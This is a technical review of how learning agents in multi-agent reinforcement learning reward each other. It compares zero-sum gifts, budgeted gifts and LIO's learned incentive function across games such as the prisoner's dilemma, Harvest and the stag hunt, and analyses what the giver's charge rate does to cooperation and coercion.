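# Budget-balanced transfers and free reward incentives between learning agents

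## How learning agents reward each other, and who pays

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each pursuing its own reward. Usually all reward comes from the environment. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents send reward to one another, and other groups have since built similar channels. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, call this approach peer incentivization. It is meant to get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, which are games in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when all act that way.

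A peer incentive is a reward or penalty that one learning agent, the giver, gives to another, the recipient, in addition to the reward from the environment. Sending one may reduce the giver's own reward by the full amount, by a fraction of it, or not at all. The size of this reduction affects how much cooperation peer incentives produce and how easily one agent can use them against another.

### Agents, policies and reward

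An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called its reward. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of picking each available action, based on what the agent has observed. In most of this literature, a neural network computes those probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

Policy-gradient learning is a common way to adjust an agent's parameters. After the agent plays through an episode, the algorithm takes each action and adds up the reward that came afterwards, usually counting later reward for a little less. It compares this sum with what the agent normally gets from that position, then adjusts the parameters so that actions with better-than-normal results become more probable. Environment reward, which comes from the task itself, goes into the same sum as reward from another agent, so a unit of either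 has the same effect on the policy.

A peer incentive is closer to a training signal than to a payment, because it changes what the recipient tends to do after later updates and cannot affect the action already taken. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a gift generally shows its effect only after many updates spread over several episodes, so a giver that looks for a benefit within the current episode may see none.

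### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two agents who each either cooperate or defect. Yang and colleagues and Altmann and colleagues use the same payoffs, with agent 1's number first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases. Researchers call the first gap "greed" and the second "fear", though the terms refer only to payoff inequalities. Agent 2 has the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them −1 each. Other payoffs would work too, as long as an agent gets the most from defecting alone, followed by mutual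 cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

Yang and colleagues work out what a learner does in this game. Let θ be the probability that agent 2 cooperates, and let η_C and η_D be the incentives that agent 1 attaches to agent 2's cooperation and defection. One exact gradient step changes θ by

$$k\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1),$$

where k is a positive constant. Without incentives the bracket equals −1, so the probability of cooperation falls at every step, whatever agent 1 is doing. It starts to rise once the incentive for cooperating exceeds the incentive for defecting by more than 1, which is the amount that cooperation costs agent 2 in the payoff table.

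Agent 2's cooperation raises agent 1's payoff by 2, from −2 to 0 if agent 1 defects and from −3 to −1 if agent 1 cooperates. Cooperating lowers agent 2's own payoff by only 1, so the agents have room for a bargain, and a reward channel is one way to make it.

### The recipient's side and the giver's side

Write g(i→j) for the incentive that agent i sends to agent j. In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, recipient j learns from

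$$\text{total}_j = \text{env}_j + \sum_{i \neq j} g(i \to j),$$

that is, environment reward plus all incentives received. For the giver's side, let the charge rate c be the share of each unit of incentive that the giver loses, a number between 0 and 1. An agent that both gives and receives rewards then has

$$\text{total}_i = \text{env}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g(j \to i) - c \sum_{j \neq i} g(i \to j).$$

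Each gift adds its full amount to the recipient's reward and subtracts that amount times the charge rate c from the giver's. The group's total reward is therefore its environment reward plus (1 − c)G, where G is the sum of all gifts. When c is 1, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so the incentive is a budget-balanced transfer and the group's total equals its environment reward. When c is 0, the incentive is free, and each unit given raises the group's total by one unit.

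Penalties need separate accounting because the giver is charged for the size of the incentive, regardless of its sign. A penalty of size p takes p from the recipient and cp from the giver, where c is the charge rate. The group's total therefore falls by (1 + c)p, which is above zero for every c between 0 and 1.

The main designs for rewards sit on the scale as follows.

| Design | Charge rate | What the giver loses | Effect on the group's total reward |
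|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gift | 1 | The full value of the gift | None |
| Gift from a budget | 0 while the budget lasts | Budget that it could not have spent on itself | Rises by the value of the gift |
| LIO | 0 in the reward its policy learns from | A small, separately weighted cost in the training of its incentive function | Rises by the value of the incentive |
| Free additive reward | 0 | Nothing | Rises by the value of the reward |

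Lupu and Precup introduced the zero-sum and budgeted gifts. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), fits the scale only roughly, because the cost affects only the part of the agent that sets incentives, not the part that chooses ordinary actions. The weight on that cost is 0 in their prisoner's dilemma experiments and 0.0001 in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agent clears waste from a river.

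A budget caps the incentive an agent can give through a channel per step or per episode, but doesn't charge the agent for giving. The cap is set separately from the charge rate. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a related model of evolving populations, in which a rewarder or punisher gives up ε of its own payoff to change another player's payoff by δ. The ratio ε/δ corresponds to the charge rate. The paper does not report results by this ratio alone, because ε determines how far rewarders and punishers fall behind their competitors, while δ enters the welfare calculation directly. Similarly, a channel with a charge rate of 0.1 and incentives of at most 1 is very different from one with the same charge rate and incentives of at most 100.

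The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the charge's effect. Agent 1 must offer more than 1 to make cooperation better for agent 2, and agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1, so an offer g at charge rate c benefits agent 1 whenever g > 1 and cg < 2. At a charge rate of 1, the offer can be between 1 and 2. At 0.1 it can go up to 20, and at 0 it has no upper limit. In theory, then, a full charge still allows cooperation here, but agent 1 no longer benefits from offering more than the cooperation is worth. Whether learning agents find the beneficial offers is an empirical question.

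### Two meanings of reward shaping

Altmann and colleagues describe their scheme as a form of reward shaping. The term can confuse readers, because the best-known theorem about reward shaping concerns additions to the reward that do not change which behaviour is optimal.

In the broad sense, shaping means adding an extra term F to the environment reward R. The designer trains the agent on R + F but still evaluates it on R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The extra term can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward instead of reaching the goal.

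Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward, and they supplied a form that avoids them. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight by which reward shrinks per step of delay. Along a path the additions cancel: the potential of each state comes in when the agent arrives and goes out again when it leaves. All that remains, over a whole run, is minus the potential of the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so circling brings no advantage, and whichever policy was best before is still best. This is potential-based shaping. Designers use it to speed up learning.

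The result extends to several learners. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the statement in both directions. If every agent's added reward has the potential-based form, the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If the added reward has any other form, some game exists in which the equilibria may change. (The theorem fixes the set of equilibria. Which member of the set the learners end up in can still differ.)

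Peer incentives are reward shaping only in the broad sense, in which the added reward can change the best behaviour. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one state in which to choose, so a potential-based term would add the same constant to cooperating and to defecting, and defection would remain better by 1. An incentive that turns defectors into cooperators must therefore depend on the action and change which action is best. This means no invariance theorem protects the recipient's original objective, and a giver that can reward cooperation can also reward behaviour that suits only the giver.

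### Measuring cooperation and coercion

Two working measures make the designs comparable. Neither is a standard term in the literature.

Cooperation gain is the rise in the group's total environment reward compared with the same game without the channel. It uses R alone, as is the practice when evaluating behaviour in single-agent shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's environment reward is −4 when both agents defect, −3 when only one does and −2 when both cooperate, so if both defect without the channel, the cooperation gain is at most 2.

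Coercive leverage is how far a giver can use the channel to leave another agent worse off than it would be without the channel, or to extract concessions by threatening to do so. Penalties are the clearest example. If agent 1 defects and attaches a penalty of 1.5 to agent 2's defection, agent 2 gets −3.5 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate with a defector, which leaves it 1 below the −2 it got without the channel. Agent 1 then rarely has to levy the penalty, so it loses little reward even at a charge rate of 1. Coercion can also make a channel's cooperation gain positive, as it does here by raising the group's environment reward from −4 to −3.

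Rewards can produce the same pair of actions, but it is then less clear whether agent 2 does badly. If agent 1 defects and sends agent 2 a reward of 1.5 for cooperating, agent 2 receives −3 from the environment and −1.5 in total. This is better than the −2 it would get from mutual defection if the incentive counts, and worse if it does not. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they matched a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner: the LIO agent defected, its partner cooperated, and collective reward settled near −3. The partner got something in return for cooperating if the incentive represents something its owner can use. If the incentive is only a number in a training loop, the partner gave up environment reward for nothing. Yang and colleagues treat preventing such misuse of incentives as an open problem.

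For the same reason, papers need to report total reward both with and without the incentives. Suppose two agents both defect and each sends the other a free reward of 3, the cap that Yang and colleagues set for this game. The group's total with incentives is −4 + 6 = 2, which is higher than the −2 from mutual cooperation without gifts, even though neither agent has cooperated. At a charge rate of 1, the same gifts leave the total at −4. The inflation is the term (1 − c)G from the group's sum, so for rewards the two totals are equal only under budget balance. The total without incentives shows whether behaviour improved, while the total with them shows what the learners were being pushed towards and, where a charge or penalty uses up something of value, how much was used up to get cooperation.

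Models of evolving populations often include incentives in welfare, which can be reasonable when a favour benefits the recipient more than it burdens the giver. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, a peer reward increases welfare whenever δ is larger than ε (a charge rate below 1), while a peer punishment always reduces it because both the punisher and the punished lose. They find that punishment promotes cooperation most strongly and that reward does more for welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) studies incentives from an outside institution, subtracts the institution's spending from welfare, and reports a systematic gap between the incentives that maximise cooperation and those that maximise welfare. A free reward between two learning programs also creates a surplus on paper, but nothing of value backs that surplus unless a designer arranges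 it.

Papers on learning agents differ in whether they count gifts when they measure how well a group does. Altmann and colleagues define social welfare as the undiscounted sum of rewards from the environment. Lupu and Precup define an agent's return as environment reward plus gifts received, and they plot the average return. In their test game, ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Under one budget rule, each agent can give away up to 40 per episode, so gifts alone could raise the average return by as much as 40. Under the other, an agent gains 1 unit of budget for every two apples it collects, so gifts could add up to 50% to the reward from apples. Gifts probably inflated the average only slightly by the end of training, when agents had almost stopped giving, but the earlier parts of the curves are harder to interpret. Their measure of sustainability, the average time step at which agents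 collect environment reward, does not count gifts.

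## Giving rewards as an action: zero-sum gifts and gifts from a budget

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to add giving to the actions they can already choose from, as Lupu and Precup did. They did not prescribe when an agent should give, so agents had to learn by trial and error whether giving was worthwhile. Their experiment was the first to compare gifts that reduce the giver's own reward with gifts that do not.

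They tried three rules for giving. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses as much reward as it gives, but it can give as often as it likes. Under the fixed budget, an agent can give up to 40 units per episode, after which the action stops working. Under the replenishable budget, an agent starts each episode with nothing to give and gains 1 unit for every two apples it collects. Gifts received do not add to this budget, since agents could then use them to give further gifts.

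### The Harvest experiment

Lupu and Precup used Harvest, a game that Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2017. Ten agents collect apples during an episode of 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent gains by picking the last apple in a patch, but the whole group loses the apples that would have grown there.

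Agents can also fire a tagging beam, which removes anyone it hits for 25 steps. The shooter earns nothing and the target is not fined, but there is one fewer competitor during that time. The gift is a second beam with the same range. It gives 1 unit of reward in total, split equally among the other agents in range, so three recipients each get a third of what an apple is worth. Agents cannot tell one another apart, so they cannot favour a particular partner or remember who gave to them.

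Each agent learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of every available action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random to explore. All of its actions are random at the start of training, and fewer are random as training goes on.

Perolat and colleagues had found that returns in Harvest collapse when agents become quick at picking apples and strip the orchard. The agents recover by tagging each other often enough to keep the number of active pickers at a level the orchard can support. Lupu and Precup reproduced this with agents that had no gift action. Both budgeted versions had an equally deep and long collapse, between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The zero-sum agents had only a small dip and reached their best performance near episode 2,500, almost 2,000 episodes before the others.

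All four versions nevertheless ended training with the same number of active agents, the same equality of returns and similar performance. Zero-sum gifting therefore improved cooperation greatly during the collapse but hardly at all by the end of training. Lupu and Precup argue that a temporary collapse still matters because agents exploiting a real resource could do serious damage before they learn a sustainable policy.

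The measure of return includes gifts received, but this cannot explain why the budgeted agents did worse. Budgeted gifts add to the group's total, so counting them can only raise those agents' measured return, while zero-sum gifts cancel out in the average. The sustainability measure, which excludes gifts, shows the same pattern. The result still calls for caution because each curve averages only four sets of hyperparameters.

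### What the charge taught the agents

Lupu and Precup mainly explain the benefit of zero-sum gifts by their effect on tagging, rather than by agents rewarding each other for restraint. Early in training, an agent explores randomly and fires the gift beam whether or not it has a reason to. Under the zero-sum rule, each of these accidental gifts subtracts 1 from its reward if another agent is in range. Tagging the agents in front of it avoids this loss, so zero-sum agents have a reason to learn tagging long before apples become scarce. When apples do become scarce, they already know how to reduce the number of agents picking them.

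The firing rates fit this account. For most of the collapse period, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts and less than half as often as budgeted agents. Yet the zero-sum agents had fewer active competitors earlier in training, so their aim must have been better.

The charge also gave zero-sum givers denser feedback. A zero-sum giver gets a negative reward exactly when another agent is in range, so it quickly learns how far the beam reaches. A budgeted giver gets no reward signal, only a change in its remaining budget, and once the budget is gone the beam fails even at close range. Lupu and Precup conjecture that the same part of the network learns the range of both the gift beam and the tagging beam, so practice with gifts improves tagging. This would also explain why budgeted agents needed somewhat fewer shots than agents without gifts.

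To check whether tagging was the only factor, they took networks saved at regular intervals during training and, without retraining them, had them play with the tagging and gifting beams disabled. Each agent took its highest-rated remaining action. This separates how greedily an agent picks apples from how well it keeps others away from them.

All four versions eventually stripped the orchard. Without tagging, an agent that holds back only leaves apples for the others. But the zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they sometimes left isolated apples alone. Gifting among them levelled off during the same period, and Lupu and Precup believe that agents were using gifts to encourage restraint.

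The match in timing is the only evidence for that belief. The gift beam gives reward to every agent in range, including greedy ones, so it rewards restraint imprecisely. The zero-sum agents had also spent those episodes in an orchard that their tagging had kept from collapsing, so they had learned from different experience than agents competing for the last apples. Switching off the beams afterwards does not remove that difference.

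There is therefore little support left for the claim that giving rewards in itself promotes cooperation. Lupu and Precup showed that deducting reward from the giver can change the course of learning in a game where random exploration forces agents to give and where a useful skill happens to have the same range as the gift. Two controls, both missing from the paper, would help separate the causes. One is a beam that deducts 1 from its user's reward whenever somebody is in range but gives nobody anything. If agents with that beam also avoided the collapse, the gifts would be irrelevant. The other is a gift beam with a different range from the tagging beam.

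A later benchmark suggests that the choice of gifting rule matters little by the end of training. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) trained agents in Harvest for 50,000 episodes and measured a group environment reward of 1,230 with zero-sum gifts, 1,232 with budgeted gifts and 1,220 with no gifts, each with a reported spread of at least 20. These results agree with the common end point that Lupu and Precup found but cannot test their claim about speed.

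The same benchmark included coin games, in which cooperating means collecting coins of one's own colour and leaving the rest. In a two-agent version with scaled-down rewards, the share of own-colour coins was 0.50 with zero-sum gifts, 0.54 with budgeted gifts and 0.50 without gifts. With six agents, it was 0.16 in all three cases. Agents that ignored colour would score about one half with two agents and one sixth with six, so the agents learned little cooperation under either gifting rule, though budgeted gifts did slightly better in the two-agent game.

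### Why gifts fade

Gifting fell towards zero under all three rules in Harvest. The budgeted agents' curves stayed slightly above zero only because an agent with an empty budget sometimes chose the gift action to stand still. Lupu and Precup attribute the decline to agents learning their best response, which is to accept others' gifts and collect apples instead of giving, whatever the others do. A zero-sum giver loses the reward it gives away, while a budgeted giver loses only a step in which it could have moved towards an apple.

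Lupu and Precup take two conditions for lasting reciprocity from Stephens's work in evolutionary biology. There must be many occasions to give, and givers must be able to recognise cheaters, who take without giving back. Harvest offers many occasions to give, but its agents are anonymous, so givers cannot recognise cheaters.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) includes a small related experiment in which each player starts with five chips and must give one away or discard one every turn. The chips are game pieces rather than rewards, but the pattern was the same. Giving fell to zero when all the players were learners, but survived when a scripted partner returned the gifts. So reinforcement learning can sustain giving if something in the environment makes it benefit the giver, but a population of learners who all start from scratch does not provide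 that by itself.

Later designs avoid this problem in different ways. *History Matters* (2026) ties rewards to the action, after which two learners that had never helped each other did so at every opportunity. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) keeps the transfers zero-sum but computes the share of reward that an agent passes to each co-player from an estimate of their relationship. Because the agent no longer learns whether to give, the reward it loses by giving cannot train it to stop in the same way. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, object that gifting is one-way, and their MATE protocol lets recipients respond with tokens of their own. Plain gift actions now serve mostly as a baseline for other methods, as in Yang and colleagues'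 tests of LIO.

### Gifts in stag-hunt games

A gift that disappears by the end of training can still affect where training ends. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied this in the stag hunt, a game about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Their payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
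| Agent 1 forages | 1, r | 1, 1 |

An agent that hunts alone gets a reward of r, which Wang and colleagues set to −2 (low risk), −6 (medium risk) or −10 (high risk).

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has two stable outcomes. Hunting is the best reply to a partner who hunts, and foraging is the best reply to one who forages. What keeps agents from hunting is the risk. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting brings 2p + r(1 − p) on average, and foraging always brings 1. Hunting is therefore better only when

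$$p > \frac{1-r}{2-r},$$

which is 3/4 at low risk, 7/8 at medium risk and 11/12 at high risk. Agents that start out choosing more or less at random are far below these thresholds, so they learn to forage.

Wang and colleagues added zero-sum gifts, so each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give a fixed amount, usually 10. They prove that this doesn't change the equilibria of any one-shot game. Whatever the others do, giving lowers an agent's reward by the value of the gift and brings nothing back in that round, so the agent would always do better to make the same move without giving. No agent therefore gives in equilibrium, and each pure-strategy equilibrium of the extended game matches one in the original. Gifts can only influence which equilibrium the learners reach.

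To see whether they do, Wang and colleagues calculated basins of attraction. An equilibrium's basin is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. They modelled two agents that choose among four actions (hunt or forage, each with or without a gift) and follow the exact gradient of their own expected reward. They varied the initial tendency to give over a wide range and tried gifts from 1 to 20 at each of the three risk levels. Gifts enlarged the basin of joint hunting in every setting, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

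In their account, gifts work by reducing the recipient's risk. An agent that hunts alone at medium risk gets −6, but a gift of 10 would raise its payoff to 4, so it could keep trying the hunt until its partner joins in.

This cannot be how the effect arises in the basin calculation. The two agents choose at the same moment, so the partner's gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages. It adds the same expected amount to both options and drops out of the recipient's gradient. The giver's own cost does not drop out. Write π_H and π_F for an agent's probabilities of hunting and foraging without a gift, h and f for its total probabilities of hunting and foraging, G for its probability of giving, γ for the size of the gift and c for the charge rate. Let D be the expected advantage of hunting over foraging, given what the partner currently does. It follows from Wang and colleagues' equations,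 with the charge rate added, that the agent's preference for plain hunting over plain foraging changes at the rate

$$D\,(f\pi_H + h\pi_F) + c\,\gamma\,G\,(\pi_H - \pi_F).$$

The part with D is ordinary learning, which favours whichever move currently earns more reward. The part with γ comes from the charge for gifts, which lowers the agent's average reward. Both plain moves therefore look better than average, and the agent reinforces more strongly the one it already takes more often.

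Suppose that at medium risk each agent hunts without a gift 60% of the time, forages without a gift 10% of the time, hunts with a gift 15% of the time and forages with a gift 15% of the time. Each then hunts 75% of the time, which is below the threshold of 7/8, so foraging earns 1 more reward on average than hunting. Without gifts, two agents that hunt this often drift towards foraging. With gifts of 10, the part with D is −0.225 but the charge contributes +1.5, so the preference for hunting grows. Both agents pass the threshold before they stop giving, and they end up hunting together.

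The same push works against hunting when foraging is the more common move. But even without the push, agents end up foraging from most starting points, so joint hunting has more to gain. With free gifts (c = 0), the push disappears. The formula does not include the amount the recipient gets, so destroying the 10 units would enlarge the basin just as much as delivering them. As in Harvest, the charge appears to act on the giver's own learning and to require no exchange between the agents.

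That argument covers exact gradients in a single round. Wang and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which estimate rewards from samples, and there a gift received at a lucky moment could perhaps make hunting look safer for a while. They ran each game 1,024 times from random starting points with gifts of 10 and counted how often the agents reached the outcome with the highest total reward:

| Game | Without gifts | With zero-sum gifts |
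|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds in a row, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance (hunting alone pays 0, and so does foraging alone) | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Success in the two-agent hunt falls steeply as risk rises without gifts, but stays near 20% at every risk level with them. Gifts help most at high risk, where learners would otherwise almost never hunt. At low risk they may do slight harm, though the 3.4-point drop is a little under two standard errors and could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder.

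Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging. Joint hunting gives the pair 4 and joint foraging gives it 2, so the medium-risk result means the pair gained about 0.26 from cooperation, out of a possible 2. The gifts that produced this gain were five times what an agent earns from a successful hunt. Wang and colleagues found that riskier games need larger gifts, so a tight cap on gifts could remove most of the benefit.

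In the repeated game, each agent sees what its partner did in the previous round, so it could reward the partner for having hunted. This would make the gift a full incentive. Wang and colleagues note that new equilibria may then appear in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving gifts. Their proof does not extend to this case, and they report only preliminary results for it.

Giving also declined here. In one run, Wang and colleagues started both agents with a strong tendency to give. The agents gave often at first, then less and less, and ended up hunting together without gifts. Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the gifts are needed only during training. It also leaves little room in the one-shot game for an agent to coerce the other by withholding gifts, because both have learned never to give.

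### Gifts between simulated quantum learners

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, compared zero-sum and budgeted gifts in a setting without a tagging beam. Their agents learned by Q-learning, using a small quantum circuit with adjustable parameters instead of a neural network. The researchers simulated the circuits on ordinary computers. Two agents played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, a game in which a player who dares gets the highest reward if the other yields and the lowest if both dare. Training lasted 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds, with 15 random seeds per condition. Each gift was worth 1, and the budget was 10 per episode.

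Budgeted gifts did somewhat better than zero-sum gifts in these games, whereas zero-sum gifts did better in Harvest. In the prisoner's dilemma, zero-sum agents soon stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, like agents with no channel. Budgeted agents had brief phases of cooperation but did poorly overall. In the stag hunt, budgeted agents partly learned to hunt after seeing cooperation, while zero-sum agents did not. In chicken, budgeted agents improved late in training, while zero-sum agents did not. With the best token-exchange protocol in the same study, both agents cooperated in more than 87% of prisoner's dilemma rounds.

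The reversal makes sense if the charge helped in Harvest for the reasons that Lupu and Precup gave. These games have no tagging for agents to learn through the charge, so it mainly discourages giving. Kölle and colleagues also made giving a separate decision from the ordinary move, so a budgeted gift takes neither reward nor a turn from the giver. In the prisoner's dilemma, budgeted agents kept choosing to give more often than zero-sum agents did. Some of those choices probably had no effect, because a budget of 10 covers at most 10 gifts in 50 rounds.

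The size of the gift may explain much of this result. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used by Yang and colleagues, a gift of 1 would only make the recipient indifferent between cooperating and defecting. For the stag hunt, Kölle and colleagues plot results for a low-risk variant, where Wang and colleagues saw no benefit even from gifts of 10. Testing one gift size and one budget cannot show whether larger zero-sum gifts would have worked.

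The results show signs of exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, inequality between the two agents was high early on, especially with budgeted gifts, and Kölle and colleagues read this as phases in which one agent exploited the other. In chicken, agents with zero-sum gifts came close to the maximum possible inequality, with one agent regularly daring and the other yielding. But agents that could exchange only short messages, not rewards, reached almost the same inequality. Chicken itself has equilibria in which one agent dares and the other yields, so the gifts may merely have failed to prevent this outcome.

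The results may not carry over to other learners. The gifting agents used circuits with four quantum bits and the agents with no channel used circuits with two, so these conditions differed in more than the gifts. In the study's own version of Harvest, which had no gifting, the quantum agents did worse than a random policy for long stretches of training.

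## LIO: a learned incentive function that charges the giver lightly

When giving is an ordinary action, it lowers the giver's reward immediately, while any benefit arrives many episodes later. LIO, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, removes giving from the list of actions. Each agent has a policy and an incentive function, which learn separately. The policy chooses moves in the game and learns by ordinary policy gradients. The incentive function sets rewards for the other agents and learns from a calculation of how those rewards changed the recipients' policies and how those changes affected the giver.

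### One cycle of training

The incentive function is a neural network. At each step it takes the giver's observation and the actions the other agents just chose, and outputs a reward for each of those agents. Each reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum, so a LIO agent can reward others but cannot penalize them. Because the recipient's action is an input, the network can give different rewards for different actions.

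Training repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its environment reward plus the incentives it received.
3. All agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function, using the environment reward it collected in the new episode.

The fourth step needs some mathematics. Write η_i for the parameters of agent i's incentive function and θ_j for the parameters of agent j's policy. In step 2, agent j moves to

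$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t,$$

where β is the learning rate, π_j(a_t | o_t) is the probability that agent j gave to the action it took, and G_t is the discounted reward it collected from step t onwards. That reward includes the incentives from agent i, so the new policy depends on η_i. If J_i is agent i's environment return in the new episode, the chain rule gives

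$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

The first factor is how a small change in the incentive would have changed what agent j learned. Agent i can calculate this exactly if it knows agent j's policy and learning rule, because incentives are simply added into G_t. The second factor is how a small change in agent j's new policy would change agent i's return, which agent i estimates from the new episode. If a bigger reward for some action would have made agent j choose it more often, and agent i does better when agent j chooses it, agent i raises the reward for that action.

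Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that reuses the old episode for both updates, with a statistical correction, instead of running a new one. With this variant, the giver received less reward, results varied more between runs, and the incentives were larger than the recipient needed.

In the basic version of LIO, each giver has access to the other agents' policy parameters. In a decentralised version, the giver fits a model of each partner's policy to the actions it observes, then simulates the partner's update on that model. Both versions look ahead by only one update, which matters for the cost of giving.

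### Where the cost goes

The giver's full objective is its environment return in the new episode minus a weighted sum of the incentives it gave in the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat{\text{env}}_{i,t}\right] - w \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} g_t(i \to j).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, the hat marks quantities from the new episode, and w is the cost coefficient. This objective trains only the incentive function, so nothing is subtracted from the reward that trains the policy.

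LIO is not budget-balanced because the rewards an agent gives are not subtracted from the reward its own policy learns from. Suppose agent 2 receives −1 for pulling a lever, which lets agent 1 collect 10 at a door, and agent 1 rewards the pull with 1.1. Agent 1's policy learns from a reward of 10 and agent 2's from 0.1, a total of 10.1, although the environment's rewards total only 9. With a budget-balanced transfer, agent 1's policy would learn from 8.9 and the total would stay at 9. Raising LIO's cost coefficient w, even to 1, would leave the total at 10.1.

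Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty for giving rewards should fall on the incentive function, not the policy, because the policy does not decide what to give. This also has a practical benefit, since a penalised policy would learn to avoid situations in which the incentive function tends to give rewards, including those in which a partner cooperates. The drawback is that the agent's ordinary behaviour never adjusts to how much it gives away.

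Other researchers have described LIO as if it took incentives out of the giver's own reward. Two NeurIPS reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper wrote of agents giving out or transferring their own reward. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists LIO among methods that take incentives from the giver's returns. *D3C* (2020), which proposes a rival method, calls the cost a penalty meant to keep the budget approximately balanced. The equations do not support the first two descriptions, and the third overstates how nearly the budget balances, given the coefficients used in the experiments. Some of the plots may have encouraged the confusion. For individual training runs, Yang and colleagues plot environment reward plus incentives received minus incentives given. This accounting is budget-balanced, but the rewards that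 trained the policies were not calculated this way.

### How large the charge is

The cost coefficient is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, so giving carries no penalty at all. In Cleanup it is 0.0001, and the penalty is close to zero. An episode there lasts 50 steps and the largest incentive is 2 per step, so an agent that gave one partner the maximum throughout would give 100 and lose at most 0.01 in its objective, a hundredth of the value of an apple.

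Escape Room, the lever-and-door game in the example above, has a coefficient of 1, which is nominally a full charge. The coefficient's size has little effect, because in this game Yang and colleagues train the incentive function with one optimiser for the benefit of giving and a separate one for the cost. Both optimisers are Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 100 would make both the cost gradient and its divisor 100 times larger, leaving the step almost unchanged.

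The learning rates, 0.001 for the benefit and 0.0001 for the cost, matter more. Their ratio does not amount to a charge rate of one tenth, or any other single rate, because Adam's steps also depend on how steady each gradient is. The cost pushes incentives down in every episode, so Adam takes nearly full steps in that direction. The benefit is a noisy estimate, and when its sign flips from episode to episode, the steps largely cancel. Incentives therefore tend to shrink when the average benefit gradient is less than about a tenth of its typical size, even if the gift brings in more than it costs. They tend to grow when the benefit is small but steady, even if the gift costs more than it brings in.

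Yang and colleagues found LIO sensitive to the coefficient that sets the charge for giving, and they chose small values because large ones failed. The charge starts to push incentives towards zero at the beginning of training, but giver and recipient both need time before an incentive has a measurable effect. If the charge is too large, the incentive function ends up giving nothing. With no charge, they warn, an agent may give large incentives that serve no purpose. They report that coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well and leave open how an agent could adapt the charge as it learns.

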